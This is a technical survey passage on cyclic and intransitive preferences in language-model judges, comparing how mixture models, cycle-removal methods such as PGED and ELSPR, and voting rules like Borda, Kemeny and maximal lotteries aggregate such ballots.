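For each answer, the model draws ordering *k* with probability πₖ. With probability αₖ it then chooses at random, which allows for undecided responses. Otherwise it chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, using that ordering's scores, θᵢₖ and θⱼₖ. The researchers allowed up to five orderings and summarised each result as an effective number of orderings. Two equally weighted orderings count as 2, and two weighted 90 and 10 per cent count as about 1.4.

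| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | Populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

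\* The fitting procedure did not converge well.

Some of these orderings make sense as moral outlooks. In human participants' Moral Machine answers, the method found one ordering, with a weight of 59 per cent, that gives priority to children and pregnant women, and another, with a weight of 26 per cent, that gives priority to doctors, executives and other high-status people. Gemma 4 31B has a single ordering close to the first. Gemma 3 12B's orderings fit neither pattern.

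On factual questions, the extra orderings look more like persistent confusion about particular items. For example, Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks it 41st out of 50 in its main ordering and third in two others with a combined weight of 41 per cent.

The researchers also left out some pairs of items, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the missing frequencies. In most cases, several orderings predicted them at least as well as a single ordering did. Predictions improved most for the Moral Machine and half-lives. They improved little or not at all for jokes and populations, even though the fits had given as many as 3.49 orderings for jokes and 4.86 for populations. Those extra orderings may therefore reflect the formula's flexibility more than anything stable in the model.

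The formula also leaves part of the original puzzle unsolved. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit produced one ordering, although the earlier test had rejected a single ordering with equal noise for the same answers. Counts of 4.86 and 4.89 are close to the maximum of five, and in simulations the method recovered five orderings less accurately than four or fewer. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise correlated across comparisons could look like several orderings, and that they have no independent evidence, such as the models' written reasoning, that the orderings exist.

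How often a model makes each choice can sometimes rule out a mixture of orderings. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the three choices A over B, B over C and C over A, so if every answer comes from a ranking, the frequencies of those choices add up to at most 200 per cent. Song and colleagues used this condition to test the mixture model. Condorcet's three rankings, drawn equally often, reach the limit, with each choice made two-thirds of the time. Chawla and colleagues' formula stays within the same limit, because Bradley–Terry noise is equivalent to drawing rankings at random. A model that applies several criteria within each comparison has no such limit and can make all three choices every time.

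A total below 200 per cent is less informative because noise around a single ordering, a mixture of orderings or a weak conflict of criteria could each produce it. The many Llama results that satisfied the mixture model therefore do not show which of these produced them.

### Money pumps and good reasons

The usual argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is the money pump, which Song and colleagues cite as a reason to expect transitivity from AI systems. Suppose an agent that buys computing services for a company prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and currently has A. A trader offers to replace A with C for a small fee, and the agent accepts because it prefers C. For the same reason, it then pays to replace C with B, and B with A. The agent now has A again but has paid three fees, and the trader can start over.

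The argument assumes an agent that trades repeatedly, thinks each trade is worth the fee, and does not learn from the pattern. An agent that remembers its earlier trades can refuse the next one even if it still has no ranking of the options. The argument applies less directly to a judge, which pays no fees, but a judge's cycles still give power to whoever sets the agenda.

Nurmi (2014), in *Are We Done with Preference Rankings?*, argues that cyclic preferences can rest on good reasons. Transitivity is obvious when every comparison uses the same standard. If A is faster than B and B is faster than C, then A is faster than C. But a person may prefer A to B for one reason and B to C for another, and then it doesn't follow that they should prefer A to C. Nurmi's example is a person who compares three universities in pairs, preferring the one that is better on at least two of three criteria, which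 are research, teaching and outside influence.

The preferences in such a cycle can all be strong. Nurmi notes that with *n* options and *n* criteria, each option can beat the next by *n* − 1 criteria to 1. With ten universities and ten criteria, for example, nine criteria can support each preference in the cycle. A designer therefore can't assume that strong preferences are correct and only weak ones need repair.

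Nurmi's defence depends on counting how many criteria favour each university in a pair. If the person could score each university on all three criteria using a common scale, adding the scores would give a ranking. The defence is most convincing when no common scale exists, as may be true of rigour and vividness. Even then, good reasons for each pairwise preference do not determine which university to choose when all three are available.

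If a model's comparisons of city populations form a cycle, at least one comparison must be wrong. A cycle in its answers about jokes or moral dilemmas may instead come from several orderings, in which case no single answer need be wrong. Forcing those answers into one ranking suppresses the orderings with less weight. In the human answers to the Moral Machine, for example, a single ranking could hide the ordering with a weight of 26 per cent. This loss matters less to a designer who wants a correct answer than to one who wants to represent the preferences of a model or of the people it learned from.

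### Removing cycles after merging evaluators

Hu and colleagues developed a repair method called PGED, short for Preference Graph Ensemble and Denoise, and published the final version in *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2026). It works on a diagram with an arrow from the preferred option to the other one in each pair:

1. Each evaluator compares the options in pairs, which gives one diagram per evaluator. Each arrow has a weight that expresses the strength of the preference.
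2. The method adds up the weights across evaluators. Opposite preferences cancel, so with equal weights each total is the margin.
3. It deletes arrows until no cycle remains, keeping the total weight of the deleted arrows as small as possible. Finding the exact minimum can take too long when there are many options, so the researchers use a fast approximation.
4. It ranks each option by how many others someone could reach from it by following the remaining arrows.

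In the main test, Qwen2-72B wrote ten answers to each question and three much smaller models chose among them. Choosing the answer with the most pairwise votes gave an average score of 53.7 over five benchmarks. Merging the diagrams without removing cycles gave 54.9, and also removing the cycles gave 56.1. Removing cycles also helped when Qwen2-72B was the only evaluator, raising the score from 53.1 to 55.0. These gains are modest, and four of the five benchmarks consist of programming, mathematics or other questions with checkable answers, where a cycle is certain to contain an error.

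In another test, Hu and colleagues used the method to rank 30 models and compared the result with the AlpacaEval ranking. The average correlation was 0.725 for the full method and 0.707 without removing cycles. It fell to 0.673 when they removed cycles from each evaluator's diagram and then merged the resulting rankings. The researchers attribute the drop to lost information. A ranking records that A is above B but not how strongly the evaluator preferred A, so the merged result can't give more weight to stronger preferences.

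Hu and colleagues also prove that the method recovers the true order with high probability when there are many evaluators. The proof assumes that a true order exists and that each evaluator reverses each preference in it independently, with a probability below one half. Three evaluators are far too few for this guarantee. With ten options and a 30 per cent chance of reversal, guaranteeing a 95 per cent chance of success takes about 375 evaluators. Real evaluators also share many mistakes, as Kohli's panel did, and if a cycle comes from conflicting criteria, there may be no true order. The benchmark results are therefore better evidence for the method than the proof is.

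### Training a judge to form fewer cycles

Yu and colleagues' method, ELSPR, changes the judge rather than its ballots. They had Qwen2.5-Max compare 14 models' answers to each question in both orders, and recorded a tie whenever the two orders gave different results. A smaller judge would normally learn from all of these comparisons, including the inconsistent ones.

ELSPR first finds every group of answers in which following the arrows can lead from any answer to any other, since every cycle lies inside such a group. Within each group, it counts each answer's wins and redraws the arrows so that answers with more wins beat those with fewer, and equal totals count as ties. It then deletes every training example that conflicts with the redrawn arrows. About 80 per cent remain, and the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-7B, learns from those.

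On answers from seven other models, the share of answers in cyclic groups fell from 64.3 per cent with judges trained on all the data to 50.5 per cent with judges trained on the filtered data. Deleting a random 20 per cent of the examples had little effect, so the improvement came from the choice of examples rather than from having less data. Filtering also reduced cycles in a similar experiment with a Llama model.

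Agreement with human raters barely changed, rising from 66.5 to 67.1 per cent. It would probably have risen more if most of the deleted examples had been serious mistakes, and fallen if they had reflected standards that human raters share. The result fits the view that many cycles come from close pairs on which people disagree too. It also shows that a judge can become more consistent without becoming much more accurate. For example, a judge that always preferred the longer answer would never form a cycle, even when the shorter one was better.

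ELSPR also makes cycles harder to detect. After PGED removes an arrow, anyone with the original ballots can see which preference it overrode. But a judge trained on ELSPR's filtered examples may report a ranking, and its users can't tell from that ballot where the original judge was inconsistent.

### Repairing model 1

In the running example, model 1 chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. Model 2 ranks the options A, B, C, and model 3 ranks them B, C, A. The group's result depends on which of model 1's choices the designer reverses.

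| Choice reversed | Model 1's new ranking | Majorities | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C | A over B 2–1, A over C 2–1, B over C 3–0 | A wins |
| A over B | B, C, A | B over A 2–1, B over C 3–0, C over A 2–1 | B wins |
| B over C | C, A, B | A over B 2–1, B over C 2–1, C over A 2–1 | Cycle |

A designer who wants to change as few choices as possible cannot use that goal to choose between the repairs, because each one changes exactly one choice. With more options, the tied repairs can differ even more. Nurmi cites an example with seven options in which two rankings tie for the fewest disagreements with the original choices, yet one option comes first in one ranking and last in the other.

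Choice frequencies can break the tie. Suppose model 1 answers 40 questions about each pair and picks A over B in 36 (90 per cent), B over C in 32 (80 per cent) and C over A in 22 (55 per cent). Even splits would require changing 16, 12 and 2 answers respectively, so reversing C over A overrides the least evidence. Model 1's ballot then becomes A, B, C, and A is the Condorcet winner. Treating 55 per cent as a tie also favours A, which then beats B, ties with C and is the only undefeated option.

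The frequencies don't support the usual justification for this repair, though. If model 1 had a single ordering, A, B, C, with equal noise, it would pick A over C at least 90 per cent of the time. It does so only 45 per cent of the time, and that gap is too large to be chance in 40 answers. A mixture of orderings can't explain the frequencies either, because the cycle's three preferences, 90, 80 and 55 per cent, add up to 225, and a mixture allows at most 200. The model's slight preference for C over A more likely comes from something specific to that comparison, such as a difference that the model overlooks between neighbouring options but notices between these two. The designer may still choose A because the vote needs a winner, but shouldn't describe the repair as correcting a random error.

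Merging the three models' preferences before removing the cycle, as PGED does, gives the same winner. If each model's weight for a pair is the frequency of one choice minus the frequency of the other, and models 2 and 3 always follow their rankings, the total weights are 0.8 for A over B, 2.6 for B over C and 0.1 for C over A. Deleting the weakest arrow, C over A, leaves A first. Without the frequencies, the weights would be the original margins of 1, 3 and 1. C over A and A over B would then tie as the weakest arrow, and the winner would depend on how the program breaks ties.

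Repairing the ballots before merging them can give a different result from merging first. If model 1 picked C over A 85 per cent of the time instead of 55, its weakest preference would be B over C, at 80 per cent. Repairing its ballot first would reverse that preference and leave the group with a majority cycle. Merging first would give weights of 0.8, 2.6 and 0.7, so C over A would still be the weakest arrow and A would still win. Models 2 and 3 both prefer B to C, and merging first counts their support before any preference is given up. Other rules can use cyclic ballots without repairing them.

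## Rules that combine cyclic ballots

Some voting rules cannot use a cyclic ballot directly. Plurality voting counts first choices, but a model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no first choice. Other rules need only the number of voters who chose each option in each pair. A cyclic ballot gives a choice for each pair, just as a ranking does, so these rules can count it unchanged. Copeland's rule, the Borda count, Kemeny's rule and maximal lotteries all work this way, but they give four different results on the running example.

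### The four rules on the running example

Model 1 has the cyclic preferences just described, model 2 ranks the options A, B, C, and model 3 ranks them B, C, A. Let *n*(*a*, *b*) be the number of models that choose *a* over *b*. Then:

- *n*(A, B) = 2 and *n*(B, A) = 1
- *n*(B, C) = 3 and *n*(C, B) = 0
- *n*(C, A) = 2 and *n*(A, C) = 1

Copeland's rule gives an option one point for each option it beats by majority and half a point for each tie. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so each option has one point and all three tie.

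The Borda count normally starts from rankings. With three options, a voter's first choice gets two points, the second choice one and the last choice none. An option's points are therefore the number of options it beats on that ballot. Elkind and Shah, in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, use this fact to apply the Borda count to cyclic ballots:

Borda(*a*) = Σ *n*(*a*, *b*), summed over every other option *b*.

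A scores 2 + 1 = 3, B scores 1 + 3 = 4 and C scores 2 + 0 = 2, so B wins.

Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise choices on the ballots. The ranking A, B, C contradicts one choice of B over A and two of C over A, for a total of three. The ranking B, C, A also contradicts three, two of A over B and one of A over C. The other four rankings each contradict four to six, so the first two tie for best and the winner is either A or B.

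A maximal lottery is a random choice among the options. Write *m*(*a*, *b*) for the margin, *n*(*a*, *b*) − *n*(*b*, *a*). If lottery *p* picks option *a* with probability *p*(*a*), its expected margin over another lottery *q* is

Σ *p*(*a*) *q*(*b*) *m*(*a*, *b*), summed over all *a* and *b*.

A lottery is maximal if this sum is never negative, whatever *q* is. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) describes the search for such a lottery as a game in which two players each name an option, and the player whose option loses the majority comparison pays the other the margin. A maximal lottery is a way of playing that never loses on average, like choosing at random in rock, paper, scissors.

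Suppose A beats B by *x*, B beats C by *y*, and C beats A by *z*. The lottery has to break even against each option, which gives

*p*(A) = *y*/(*x* + *y* + *z*), *p*(B) = *z*/(*x* + *y* + *z*), *p*(C) = *x*/(*x* + *y* + *z*).

In the running example the margins are 1, 3 and 1, so the lottery picks A with probability 3/5, and B and C with probability 1/5 each. Against B, for example, the lottery wins by 1 when it picks A (three times in five) and loses by 3 when it picks C (one time in five), so its average margin is zero. With more options, a computer can find the lottery quickly by linear programming, a standard optimisation method.

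| Rule | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland: majority wins | 1 | 1 | 1 | Three-way tie |
| Borda: pairwise choices won | 3 | 4 | 2 | B wins |
| Kemeny: fewest contradictions with this option first | 3 | 3 | 5 | A, B, C ties with B, C, A |
| Maximal lottery: probability | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | Random draw |

### Why the results differ

Copeland's rule uses only the direction of each majority. B's unanimous win over C counts for no more than A's 2-to-1 win over B.

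The Borda count adds up an option's results against all the others, and B comes first because it gains so much against C. Model 1 does not affect the order, because each option beats exactly one other in model 1's cycle and so gets one point. The Borda scores would be the same if that cycle ran in the opposite direction, even though B would then beat both other options by majority. Ignoring the cycle is sensible if it is noise among options that the model values about equally, but if it comes from conflicting criteria, the Borda count discards real preferences.

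With Kemeny's rule, the result depends on which majorities are cheapest to overrule. Overruling C over A, or A over B, costs a margin of 1, while overruling B over C costs 3. The large margin therefore keeps B above C but does nothing to separate A from B. (PGED, the repair method of Hu and colleagues, deletes arrows so as to approximate the same minimum.)

In the maximal lottery, each option's probability depends on the margin between the other two. A is the most likely result because B beats C by a wide margin. A lottery that includes C loses heavily to B whenever it picks C, and only A beats B, so A needs a high probability for the lottery to tie with B on average.

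More detailed ballots break some of the ties, but the rules still disagree. Suppose model 1 again makes its three choices 90, 80 and 55 per cent of the time, which gives margins of 0.8, 2.6 and 0.1. Copeland's rule still gives a three-way tie, and B still wins the Borda count, with 3.9 points to A's 3.35. Kemeny's rule now gives only the ranking A, B, C, because the majority for C over A is now the smallest. The maximal lottery picks A 74 per cent of the time, C 23 per cent and B 3 per cent.

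The Borda count also differs from the other three rules in that it does not always choose the Condorcet winner when there is one. In an example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, three people rank three colours blue, red, green, and two rank them red, green, blue. Blue is the first choice of a majority, but red wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6. If green were not an option, blue would win by 3 to 2. Similarly, in the running example, B wins the Borda count with C included, but A beats B by 2 to 1 without C.

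Finding the winner under Kemeny's rule is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every large set of options. A program can try all the rankings of ten options, about 3.6 million, but not those of twenty. Elkind and Shah suggest a faster substitute from the economist Nicolaus Tideman, which picks the option whose defeats have the lowest total margin. In the running example the totals are 1 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C, so A and B tie again. Elkind and Shah prove that the best ranking with Tideman's winner on top contradicts at most twice as many choices as Kemeny's ranking does. In their simulations it contradicted less than 0.3 per cent more on average.

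### Why Bradley–Terry scores rank options as the Borda count does

The Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a score θ, looks like a statistical method rather than a voting rule. But when every pair has the same number of answers, *N*, it ranks the options exactly as the Borda count does. At the best-fitting scores, each option's actual number of wins equals the number that the formula predicts:

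Σ *n*(*i*, *j*) = Σ *N* × P(*i* over *j*), both summed over every other option *j*.

An option with a higher score is predicted to do better against every opponent, so it has more predicted wins. Since each option's predicted wins equal its actual wins, ordering the options by score gives the same order as their actual wins, which are their Borda points.

On the running example, the best-fitting scores are about 0.47 for B, 0 for A and −0.47 for C. The formula predicts that B beats A 61 per cent of the time, although two of the three models chose A over B.

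Developers fit this model whenever they use standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's pairwise choices. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that such training in effect applies the Borda count. Developers may therefore be using a voting rule they never chose, and that rule can fail to select the majority's favourite.

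The Bradley–Terry model and a plain count of wins are no longer equivalent when some pairs are compared more often than others. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, asked more often about closely matched options to save computation. An option compared mostly with strong options wins less often than it would against weak ones. The Bradley–Terry model adjusts for this, but a plain count of wins does not.

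### Arrow's problem with cyclic voters

Allowing cyclic ballots does not remove the conflict that Arrow discovered. In *An Axiomatic Theory of Tournament Aggregation* (1978), Monjardet proved a generalisation of Arrow's theorem for voters whose preferences are tournaments. A tournament is a set of pairwise choices with one answer for every pair and no ties, so it may contain cycles.

*Tournaments as collective decisions* (Storcken, 2021) examines rules that allow the group's preferences to be cyclic too. It considers rules that respect unanimity, treat all options alike, decide each pair independently of other options, and never let one voter prevail against everyone else. Unless voters may already have any tournament, every such rule sometimes gives the group a kind of structure that no voter is allowed to have. For example, the group sometimes has a cycle when all voters have rankings,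 as in Condorcet's example, and a cycle of more than three options when voters may have cycles of three but no longer ones. A designer therefore can't choose a rule by looking only at how cyclic the individual models' preferences are.

The condition about single voters is stronger than Arrow's ban on dictators, and Storcken shows why it is needed with a rule that counts only three of the voters. The rule puts A over B if exactly one or all three of them do, but not if exactly two do. It respects unanimity, treats the options alike, decides each pair independently and has no dictator in the usual sense. Yet any one of the three prevails when everyone else disagrees. If the result doesn't have to be a ranking, Arrow's other conditions allow majority voting, but they also allow unreasonable rules like this one.

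### When the truth itself may be a cycle

If the vote is meant to find a correct answer, the designer can ask which option is most probably correct given the ballots. The usual theory assumes a true ranking, but Elkind and Shah allow the truth to be cyclic, as it may be when options differ on several measures of quality. They assume that every tournament is equally likely to be the true one, and that each voter reports each true preference correctly with a probability *p* above one half and reverses it otherwise, independently for every pair.

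An option is best if it beats every other option in the true tournament, so a cyclic truth may have no best option. With φ = (1 − *p*)/*p*, the probability that *a* is best is

Π 1/(1 + φ^*m*(*a*, *b*)), multiplied over every other option *b*.

Suppose each answer in the running example is correct with probability 3/4, so that φ is 1/3. B is then the most likely to be best, with probability 24 per cent, followed by A with 19 per cent and C with 3 per cent. The remaining 54 per cent is the probability that the truth is a cycle, in which case none of the three is best. Before the vote, that probability was 25 per cent.

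If the truth has to be a ranking and the errors are the same, B has a 53 per cent probability of coming first, A has 41 per cent and C has 6 per cent. B leads because its second-best ranking (B, A, C) contradicts only four choices, while A's (A, C, B) contradicts six. Kemeny's rule ignores this difference because it uses only the best ranking for each option.

Elkind and Shah prove that, if the truth may be a cycle, the most probable winner is always a Borda winner when *p* is close enough to one half, and always a winner under Tideman's rule when *p* is close enough to 1. The Borda count is therefore a good choice for very unreliable judges. A designer who doesn't know *p* can list every option that is the most probable winner for some value of *p*. In simulations with five or seven voters and as many options, this list contained a single option more than 80 per cent of the time. The list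 for the running example also contains a single option, because B is the most probable winner for every *p*. But the simulated ballots were noisy copies of a ranking, so the simulations do not show how often the method gives one answer when the truth is cyclic.

The assumption of independent errors is a bigger problem for language models. Models tend to share mistakes, as Kohli's panel of nine did, which makes a margin of 3 to 0 much weaker evidence than the formula implies. A single model can also make the same mistake in every repetition. The 24 per cent for B is therefore better read as an illustration of the method than as a reliable probability.

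### Ballots with missing answers

Models refuse some questions, so one ballot may contain many more comparisons than another. In *Aggregating Incomplete Pairwise Preferences by Weight*, Terzopoulou and Endriss study how much each comparison should count. Their ballots can omit pairs and need not be transitive, but they cannot contain a cycle. The theory therefore doesn't cover model 1's cyclic ballot, though it would if model 1 declined to compare C with A.

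With that one refusal, A and C would tie with one choice each, while A would still beat B by 2 to 1. The ranking A, B, C would contradict only two choices, fewer than any other ranking, so A would win under Kemeny's rule instead of tying with B.

Terzopoulou and Endriss compare two ways of weighting a ballot. Constant weights count every comparison equally. Even weights give each voter a total of 1, shared equally among the comparisons they make. Suppose two models rank the options B, A, C and a third makes only one comparison, choosing A over B. With constant weights, B beats A by 2 to 1. With even weights, the third model's comparison counts 1, while each comparison by the other two counts 1/3 because their rankings make three comparisons each, so A beats B by 1 to 2/3.

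They prove that each method follows from a different principle. The first is that if nobody compares A or B with any other option, the group should follow the majority between A and B. Among rules whose weights depend only on the length of the ballot, only constant weights always satisfy this principle. The second is that if voters each compare one pair and their choices don't conflict, the result should stay the same when they agree to report all of one another's choices as well as their own. Only even weights satisfy this one.

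Constant weights are the more natural choice for a panel of judges looking for a correct answer, since refusing to discuss C does not make a model's opinion on A and B better evidence. Even weights are easier to defend when each ballot represents a stakeholder with an equal claim to influence. But in panels of language models, they give a model that refuses most questions more influence over the few it answers. Slama and colleagues found that refusals can follow a model's preferences, so this extra influence would not be distributed at random.

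### A version of Arrow's theorem that leads to maximal lotteries

Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, escape Arrow's conclusion by letting the group choose lotteries as well as single options, and by no longer requiring its preferences to be transitive. They represent each voter by a skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility function, φ (unrelated to the noise level φ above). The voter prefers lottery *p* to lottery *q* if φ(*p*, *q*) is positive. "Skew-symmetric" means that φ(*p*, *q*) = −φ(*q*, *p*). "Bilinear" means that the value for two lotteries is an average of the values for single options:

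φ(*p*, *q*) = Σ *p*(*a*) *q*(*b*) φ(*a*, *b*), summed over all *a* and *b*.

Ordinary expected utility is the special case in which each option has a number *u* and φ(*a*, *b*) = *u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*), so the numbers always put the options in order. An SSB function has a separate value for each pair, so it can also describe a cycle.

The theorem applies when there are at least five options and voters may have a wide enough range of preferences. Suppose the rule treats all voters alike, respects unanimous preferences between lotteries, and makes the group's preferences among the lotteries over any set of options depend only on voters' preferences among those lotteries. Then φ(*a*, *b*) can only be 1, 0 or −1 for each voter, so it cannot express strengths of preference, and the rule must add up the voters' functions. The sum for each pair is the margin, so the group's most preferred lotteries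 are the maximal lotteries, and at least one always exists. With fewer than five options, adding up the functions still meets the conditions, but other rules may too.

The theorem covers voters with cycles among single options. Brandl and Brandt place no transitivity condition on the values 1, 0 and −1, and they list separately the smaller case in which voters rank the single options. Model 1 has φ(A, B) = φ(B, C) = φ(C, A) = 1, and its favourite lottery gives each option a probability of one third. The group in Condorcet's example has the same function and favourite lottery, so a single cyclic model and that group of three consistent voters are alike in this theory.

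This approach makes the strong assumption that a voter prefers whichever lottery is more likely to produce the better result when one outcome is drawn from each. A model that ranks the options A, B, C would therefore prefer a 51 per cent chance of A and a 49 per cent chance of C to the certainty of B, even if C were a disaster and A only slightly better than B.

Even voters with a ranking can then have cyclic preferences among lotteries. Brandl and Brandt give an example with the ranking A, B, C, D:

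- lottery 1: C for certain
- lottery 2: A with probability 2/5, D with probability 3/5
- lottery 3: B with probability 3/5, D with probability 2/5

Lottery 1 beats lottery 2 because lottery 2 produces D three times in five, and C is better than D. Lottery 2 narrowly beats lottery 3, because it has a 40 per cent chance of giving the better result and lottery 3 has a 36 per cent chance. Lottery 3 beats lottery 1 because B is better than C. Anyone who thinks rational preferences must be transitive will reject the theorem's assumptions, but a designer who has already accepted model 1's ballot has less reason to object.

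### Chance in consequential decisions

Many people would object to settling an important decision by lottery. They have a good argument in the running example, where the maximal lottery picks C one time in five even though all three models prefer B to C.

This could not happen if every ballot were a ranking. Any model that ranked B above C would also rank B above everything below C, so B would do at least as well as C against every other option, and the lottery would never pick C. But Model 1 prefers B to C, C to A, and A to B. If it abstained, the maximal lotteries would be the mixtures of A and B, so its ballot raises C's chance from zero to 20 per cent even though it prefers B to C.

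The result doesn't violate Brandl and Brandt's unanimity condition, because that condition applies before the draw. Model 1 would object to moving C's share of the probability to B, since A is the most likely result and model 1 prefers C to A and A to B. But if the draw picks C, all three models would rather have B. A designer could first remove any option to which all the models prefer the same alternative. This would eliminate C, and A would then beat B by 2 to 1. But if all three voters were copies of model 1, this step would eliminate every option.

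When there is a correct answer, the maximal lottery can be much less accurate. If the truth is a ranking and each answer in the running example is correct with probability 3/4, choosing B has a 53 per cent chance of picking the best option, compared with 36 per cent for the maximal lottery.

Small changes in the ballots can also change the lottery abruptly. With the choice frequencies given earlier, C has a 23 per cent chance of being chosen because model 1 picks it over A 55 per cent of the time. If that figure fell to 49 per cent, A would be the Condorcet winner and C's chance would drop to zero.

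One defence of lotteries is that, apart from exact ties, they use chance only when there is no Condorcet winner. Without one, every option loses to or ties with some other option in a head-to-head vote. The rules that avoid lotteries often leave a tie that someone has to break, as Copeland's and Kemeny's do here. If a program breaks it by taking the first option in its list, the decision is just as arbitrary but less visible. Maura-Rivero and colleagues make a similar point about training chatbots. When people's preferences form an evenly balanced cycle, the Borda count gives all the answers the same score. Small accidents in training may then lead the chatbot to keep giving one answer, although people like it no better than the others.

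Brandl and Brandt also use the lottery to answer the money pump, the argument that a trader can charge an agent with cyclic preferences for one exchange after another. If the agent can choose among all lotteries from the start, it takes its favourite and has no reason to pay for an exchange. But once the draw from model 1's favourite lottery produces A, model 1 will again prefer C and may pay to get it. The answer is therefore complete only if the draw is binding, or if the probabilities represent shares of something divisible.

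Brandl and Brandt give an example of such sharing in which 100 delegates vote on four proposals for dividing a tax budget. The majorities form a cycle, and the maximal lottery gives weights of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 to three of the proposals and none to the fourth. The delegates can average the proposals in those proportions instead of drawing one. Similarly, a team of agents could give 60 per cent of its computing time to plan A and 20 per cent each to plans B and C. This makes sense only if part of a plan is worth a proportionate part of the whole, which is not true of building half a bridge, for example.

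A lottery suits decisions that recur often or concern something divisible, but not a unique, irreversible decision that has a correct answer. For a decision of the latter kind, a designer can still calculate the maximal lottery and treat a wide spread of probabilities as a warning that the votes do not support any option. The system could then keep the existing arrangement or ask a person to decide.

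### Approval ballots

A designer can also avoid cycles by not asking voters to rank the options. On an approval ballot, the voter marks each option as acceptable or not, and the option with the most approvals wins. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) discusses approval voting as one way for an AI system to serve several people with conflicting interests. It cites a proposal by Prasad to use approval voting for the highest-level decisions in AI design, to find what most people consent to.

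The group's preferences cannot form a cycle either, because they order the options by number of approvals, perhaps with ties. Voters who approve both A and B, or neither, do not affect the margin between them, so the margin is A's approvals minus B's. Brandl and Brandt show that their rule becomes approval voting when each voter divides the options into two classes.

Approval ballots lose every preference within a class. In the running example, nothing in model 1's pairwise choices indicates where it would draw the line, since it has no best or worst option. If it approves all three options or none, it has no influence. The result then depends on how strict the other two models are:

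| Model 2 approves | Model 3 approves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | A and B tie |
| A, B | B | B wins |
| A | B, C | All three tie |

In the last row, B and C tie although every model prefers B to C. The options a model calls acceptable may also depend on the wording of the question, and two models with the same ranking may approve different numbers of options. Approval ballots are most useful when the designer wants to know which options are acceptable, for example which plans no agent considers unsafe. If the models find all the options acceptable, the designer still needs pairwise choices to decide between them.

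### Tests with language models

Few researchers have compared voting rules on language models' ballots. Zhao and colleagues ran an early comparison in 2024, using eight models that are now several generations old. They had ten agents built on the same model rank the possible answers to exam questions, then combined the rankings using various rules. As a baseline, they used the ballot of one agent picked at random.

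On MMLU, a set of four-choice questions on many subjects, GPT-4's accuracy rose from a baseline of 75.6 per cent with one agent's ballot to 82.5 per cent with plurality voting. The Borda count and four other rules for ranked ballots each reached 81.9 per cent. For Qwen1.5-110B, the baseline and all the rules for ranked ballots scored between 72.7 and 72.9 per cent. On the harder MMLU-Pro, which has ten choices per question, the Borda count beat plurality by 2 points for GPT-3.5 but lost to it by 1.6 points for GLM-4-9B.

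No rule was best in every case, and whether voting helped depended more on the model than on the rule. Three agents were enough to get most of the benefit. In groups of ten GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 agents, most rules still performed well until about four agents were replaced with ones that voted at random.

The study cannot show how the rules handle cyclic ballots, because every ballot was a ranking. The agents in each panel were also copies of one model and probably agreed on most questions. When most voters agree, nearly all rules pick the same winner. Two of the tested rules, minimax and ranked pairs, can be applied to pairwise choices. Minimax picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest. Ranked pairs accepts majorities from the largest to the smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle. On the running example, both leave A and B tied, as Kemeny's rule does.

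In *Generative AI voting* (2026), Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras studied inconsistent ballots directly. They had six language models vote in place of real people. They gave the model each person's age, politics, priorities and other details, and asked how that person would vote. Some of the data came from a 2023 vote in Aarau, Switzerland, in which residents chose local projects to fund from a public budget.

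The models voted in several formats, such as choosing one project, approving several or dividing points among them. Majumdar and colleagues use "intransitivity" to mean that choices change with the format. Their results therefore concern the format effects that Hung measured, not cycles such as A over B, B over C and C over A. People's choices agreed across formats 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with between 71 and 76 per cent for four of the models. Llama 3 8B was the most consistent of the four, but only because it kept selecting from a small set of projects.

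The researchers then compared ways of choosing the projects. The simplest, which they call utilitarian greedy, funds the most popular projects in turn until the money runs out. The method of equal shares gives every voter an equal part of the budget and funds a project only if its supporters' parts together cover its cost.

For example, suppose four agents share 100 hours of computing time, 25 hours each. Agents 1, 2 and 3 support project X, which needs 100 hours. Agents 1 and 2 also support project Y, which needs 50 hours. Agent 4 supports project Z, which needs 25 hours. The greedy method gives all 100 hours to X. Under equal shares, X's supporters have only 75 hours between them, so the agents fund Y and Z instead.

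Equal shares was less affected by inconsistent ballots than the greedy method. When the ballot format changed, its winning projects stayed the same 12.2 per cent more often, and its winners in different formats agreed more than 80 per cent. It was also less affected by inaccurate ballots. In the actual Aarau vote, the models' individual ballots matched those of the people they represented only about 6 per cent of the time. But equal shares and a similar proportional method chose sets of projects that agreed, on average, 69.9 per cent with the sets based on people's own votes. This agreement was 31.6 per cent higher than the greedy method's.

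Part of this advantage arises because equal shares selects more winners. It funds many cheap projects that need little support, and these tend to win regardless of who votes. When Majumdar and colleagues counted only as many winners as the greedy method had, the advantage in agreement with people's votes fell from 31.6 to 22.8 per cent. Stability also does not show that a result is good, since a rule that ignored the ballots would be perfectly stable. Agreement with people's own votes is stronger evidence because it compares the result with something outside the models.

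Equal shares is promising when several models divide a budget or choose a set of projects, but it does not help when they must choose exactly one option, as a judge or a team with a single plan must. No study has yet compared Copeland's rule, the Borda count, Kemeny's rule and maximal lotteries for choosing one option from cyclic ballots cast by language models.

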